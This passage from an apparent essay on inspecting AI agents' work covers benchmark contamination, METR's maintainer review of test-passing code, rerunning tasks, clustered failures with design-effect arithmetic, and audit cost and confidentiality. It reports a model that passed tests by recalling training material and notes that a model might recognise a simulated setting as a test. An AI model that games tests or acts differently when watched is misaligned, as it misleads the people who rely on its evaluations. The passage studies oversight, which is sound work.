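Some of the models OpenAI tested produced right answers by remembering material from their training. All of them could reproduce parts of the original human fixes or problem descriptions from SWE-benchVerified, which means they had seen some of that material in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the descriptions alone. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes. Its code could pass the tests, but this kind of memory wouldn't help a company with a new fault in its private software, because no answer would have been published.

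### Passing the tests and doing the job

An automated test covers only what its author thought of, so it can miss errors even though it seems to offer what auditors lack, an easy and impartial check on whether the result is right. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of the software's maintainers.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether they would accept it into the project and, if not, whether the code failed to fix the fault, broke something else or was merely badly written.

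METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

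The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because each had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. Maintainers also rejected some code that would have worked, only because it was untidy. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for the models that companies use now. But the result fits well with OpenAI's. The same tests could reject correct code and accept code that maintainers didn't want, and each study mainly found the kind of error that its choice of cases could reveal.

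METR used the 47 human changes to estimate how often its reviewers reject acceptable work. Nobody outside the PCAOB knows that rate for its inspectors. An inspector of agents' work could likewise mix in some tasks that other experts had already judged sound. Adjusting the agents' results for this rate would be fair only if reviewers were about equally likely to reject good work from people and from agents.

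### Doing the task again

An inspector can often have an agent repeat a task, which would be far too expensive with an audit. OpenAI, for example, could run o3 on each problem 64 times.

Rerunning tasks is a good way to measure how reliable an agent is, but a poor way to check whether it did a particular task correctly. Suppose an agent gets a type of task right 80% of the time and its errors are random. If an inspector reruns a task that it failed, the new answer will be right four times out of five, but she will still have to work out which of the two answers is correct. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the answers will match and both will be wrong.

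Many tasks can't be repeated safely. If the agent sent emails or moved money, the inspector would have to simulate the original setting, and the model might recognise it as a test. The original model may also no longer be available. Developers replace their models every few months, so a report that took as long as the PCAOB's could describe a model that nobody still used. Inspectors would have to report results by version and publish them quickly, and they should be wary of combining versions to get a bigger sample.

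### When one fault repeats across many tasks

A mistake by one careless auditor usually affects a few clients, but a fault in an AI model can affect every customer who asks it for the same kind of work. If KPMG's agents misread a certain type of contract, the mistake could appear in the files of all 500 teams at once, and 500 reviewers would each have to notice it separately.

A sample of agent tasks is less informative than its size suggests when failures cluster by kind of job. Suppose inspectors review 300 tasks, 10 from each of 30 kinds of job, such as reading leases or checking invoices. If lease tasks tend to pass or fail together, inspectors learn little from the tenth that they hadn't learned from the first nine.

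Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation. At 0, one failure in a group says nothing about the other tasks in it. At 1, all the tasks in a group succeed or fail together. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated failure rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks reviewed in each group and ρ is the correlation. With 10 tasks per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. Dividing 300 by 5.5 gives about 55, so the 300 reviews provide about as much information as 55 reviews of unrelated tasks.

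If 30 of the 300 tasks had failed, an inspector who ignored the clustering would report a 95% interval of about 7% to 14% for the failure rate. Accounting for the clustering would widen the interval to about 4.5% to 21%.

Inspectors can avoid much of this loss by reviewing fewer tasks of each kind. The table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and assumes that agents do many more kinds of task than inspectors can sample.

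| Kinds of job sampled | Tasks reviewed of each kind | Total reviews | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 2 | 45 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 1.5 | 200 |

With 30 kinds of job, increasing the number of reviews from 90 to 300 adds only as much information as reviewing ten unrelated tasks. Spreading the 300 reviews over 150 kinds of job is far better.

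The 0.5 is an assumption, and inspectors would have to estimate the real figure from their results. The formula also can't account for a change that affects every kind of job at once, such as a new version of the model. Inspectors may learn little about the new version from even the best sample of the old version's work.

Shared faults have one advantage for inspectors. Once inspectors know that an agent misreads a certain type of lease, they can search the register for every task involving that type. An audit firm might have to go through hundreds of files to find such leases.

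### Auditing the developer or inspecting the work

Much of the debate about outside scrutiny of AI concerns audits of the companies that develop it. Illinois's SB 315 deals with such audits. California's AB 1405 began as a bill to enrol AI auditors with a state agency. Published proposals for "frontier AI auditing" would have outsiders check the safety and security claims made by developers of the most advanced models. An auditor could do all of this work well without examining any task that a customer had delegated to an AI agent.

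The choice between inspecting an agent's developer and inspecting the agent's work is similar to the PCAOB's choice between inspecting a firm's quality control system and inspecting its audits. An outside auditor who examines the developer may find a fault in the model before it spreads to thousands of customers, and the case for doing so is stronger when more failures share a cause. But the quality of the work also depends on the customer's instructions, the data the agent receives and whether anyone checks the result, and the developer's auditor would see little of this.

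AI companies delegate some of their own research to agents. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, could draw a random sample of those tasks and check how well the agents did them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its risks, doesn't mention this work. An embedded evaluator could check its quality. But someone who spends every day in the company's offices may find it harder to stay independent, and the company shouldn't be able to choose which tasks she sees.

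### Cost, confidentiality and missing standards

Expert review is expensive. Each grader in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days, so they could examine only two papers. OpenAI's 138 problems required at least 828 individual reviews. Few companies would pay for this much review to check routine work, and for many small tasks the review would cost more than the work.

AI reviewers could reduce the cost by reading everything and passing the doubtful cases to human experts. The experts would also need to read a random sample of the work the AI had approved to learn what it misses. Using a different model for the reviewer than for the agent would help, since a model that misreads a lease may misread it again when checking.

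Confidentiality is a problem because an agent's log can contain anything the agent was allowed to see. Oath's system connects directly to its clients' bank accounts and document stores, so a full record of its work would be very sensitive. Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for one of their two papers because the original research was still unpublished. Sealing the records with fingerprints wouldn't solve this, because an inspector would still have to read the ones selected for inspection. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the PCAOB access to audit files and limits what it may disclose. A private inspector would need a contract that sets both the access and the limits, and the company could refuse to sign it.

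The lack of standards for agents' work may be the hardest problem. PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with written rules the auditor knew beforehand, and they still disagree with auditors about how much evidence is enough. There is no general rule for how many leases an agent should read or how many sources it should check. Kirgis and colleagues used a conference's criteria. METR relied on the maintainers' judgement, and warns that the maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code.

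OpenAI's audit found tests that failed models for not meeting unstated requirements, such as using a name nobody had told them or adding a feature nobody had requested. An inspector who invents the standard after reading the work could be unfair in the same way. For the leases, the company could have told the agent at the start to open every document, quote each clause it relied on and list any file it couldn't read. An inspector could check all three from the log, and the person who assigned the task would know what the answer should be based on.
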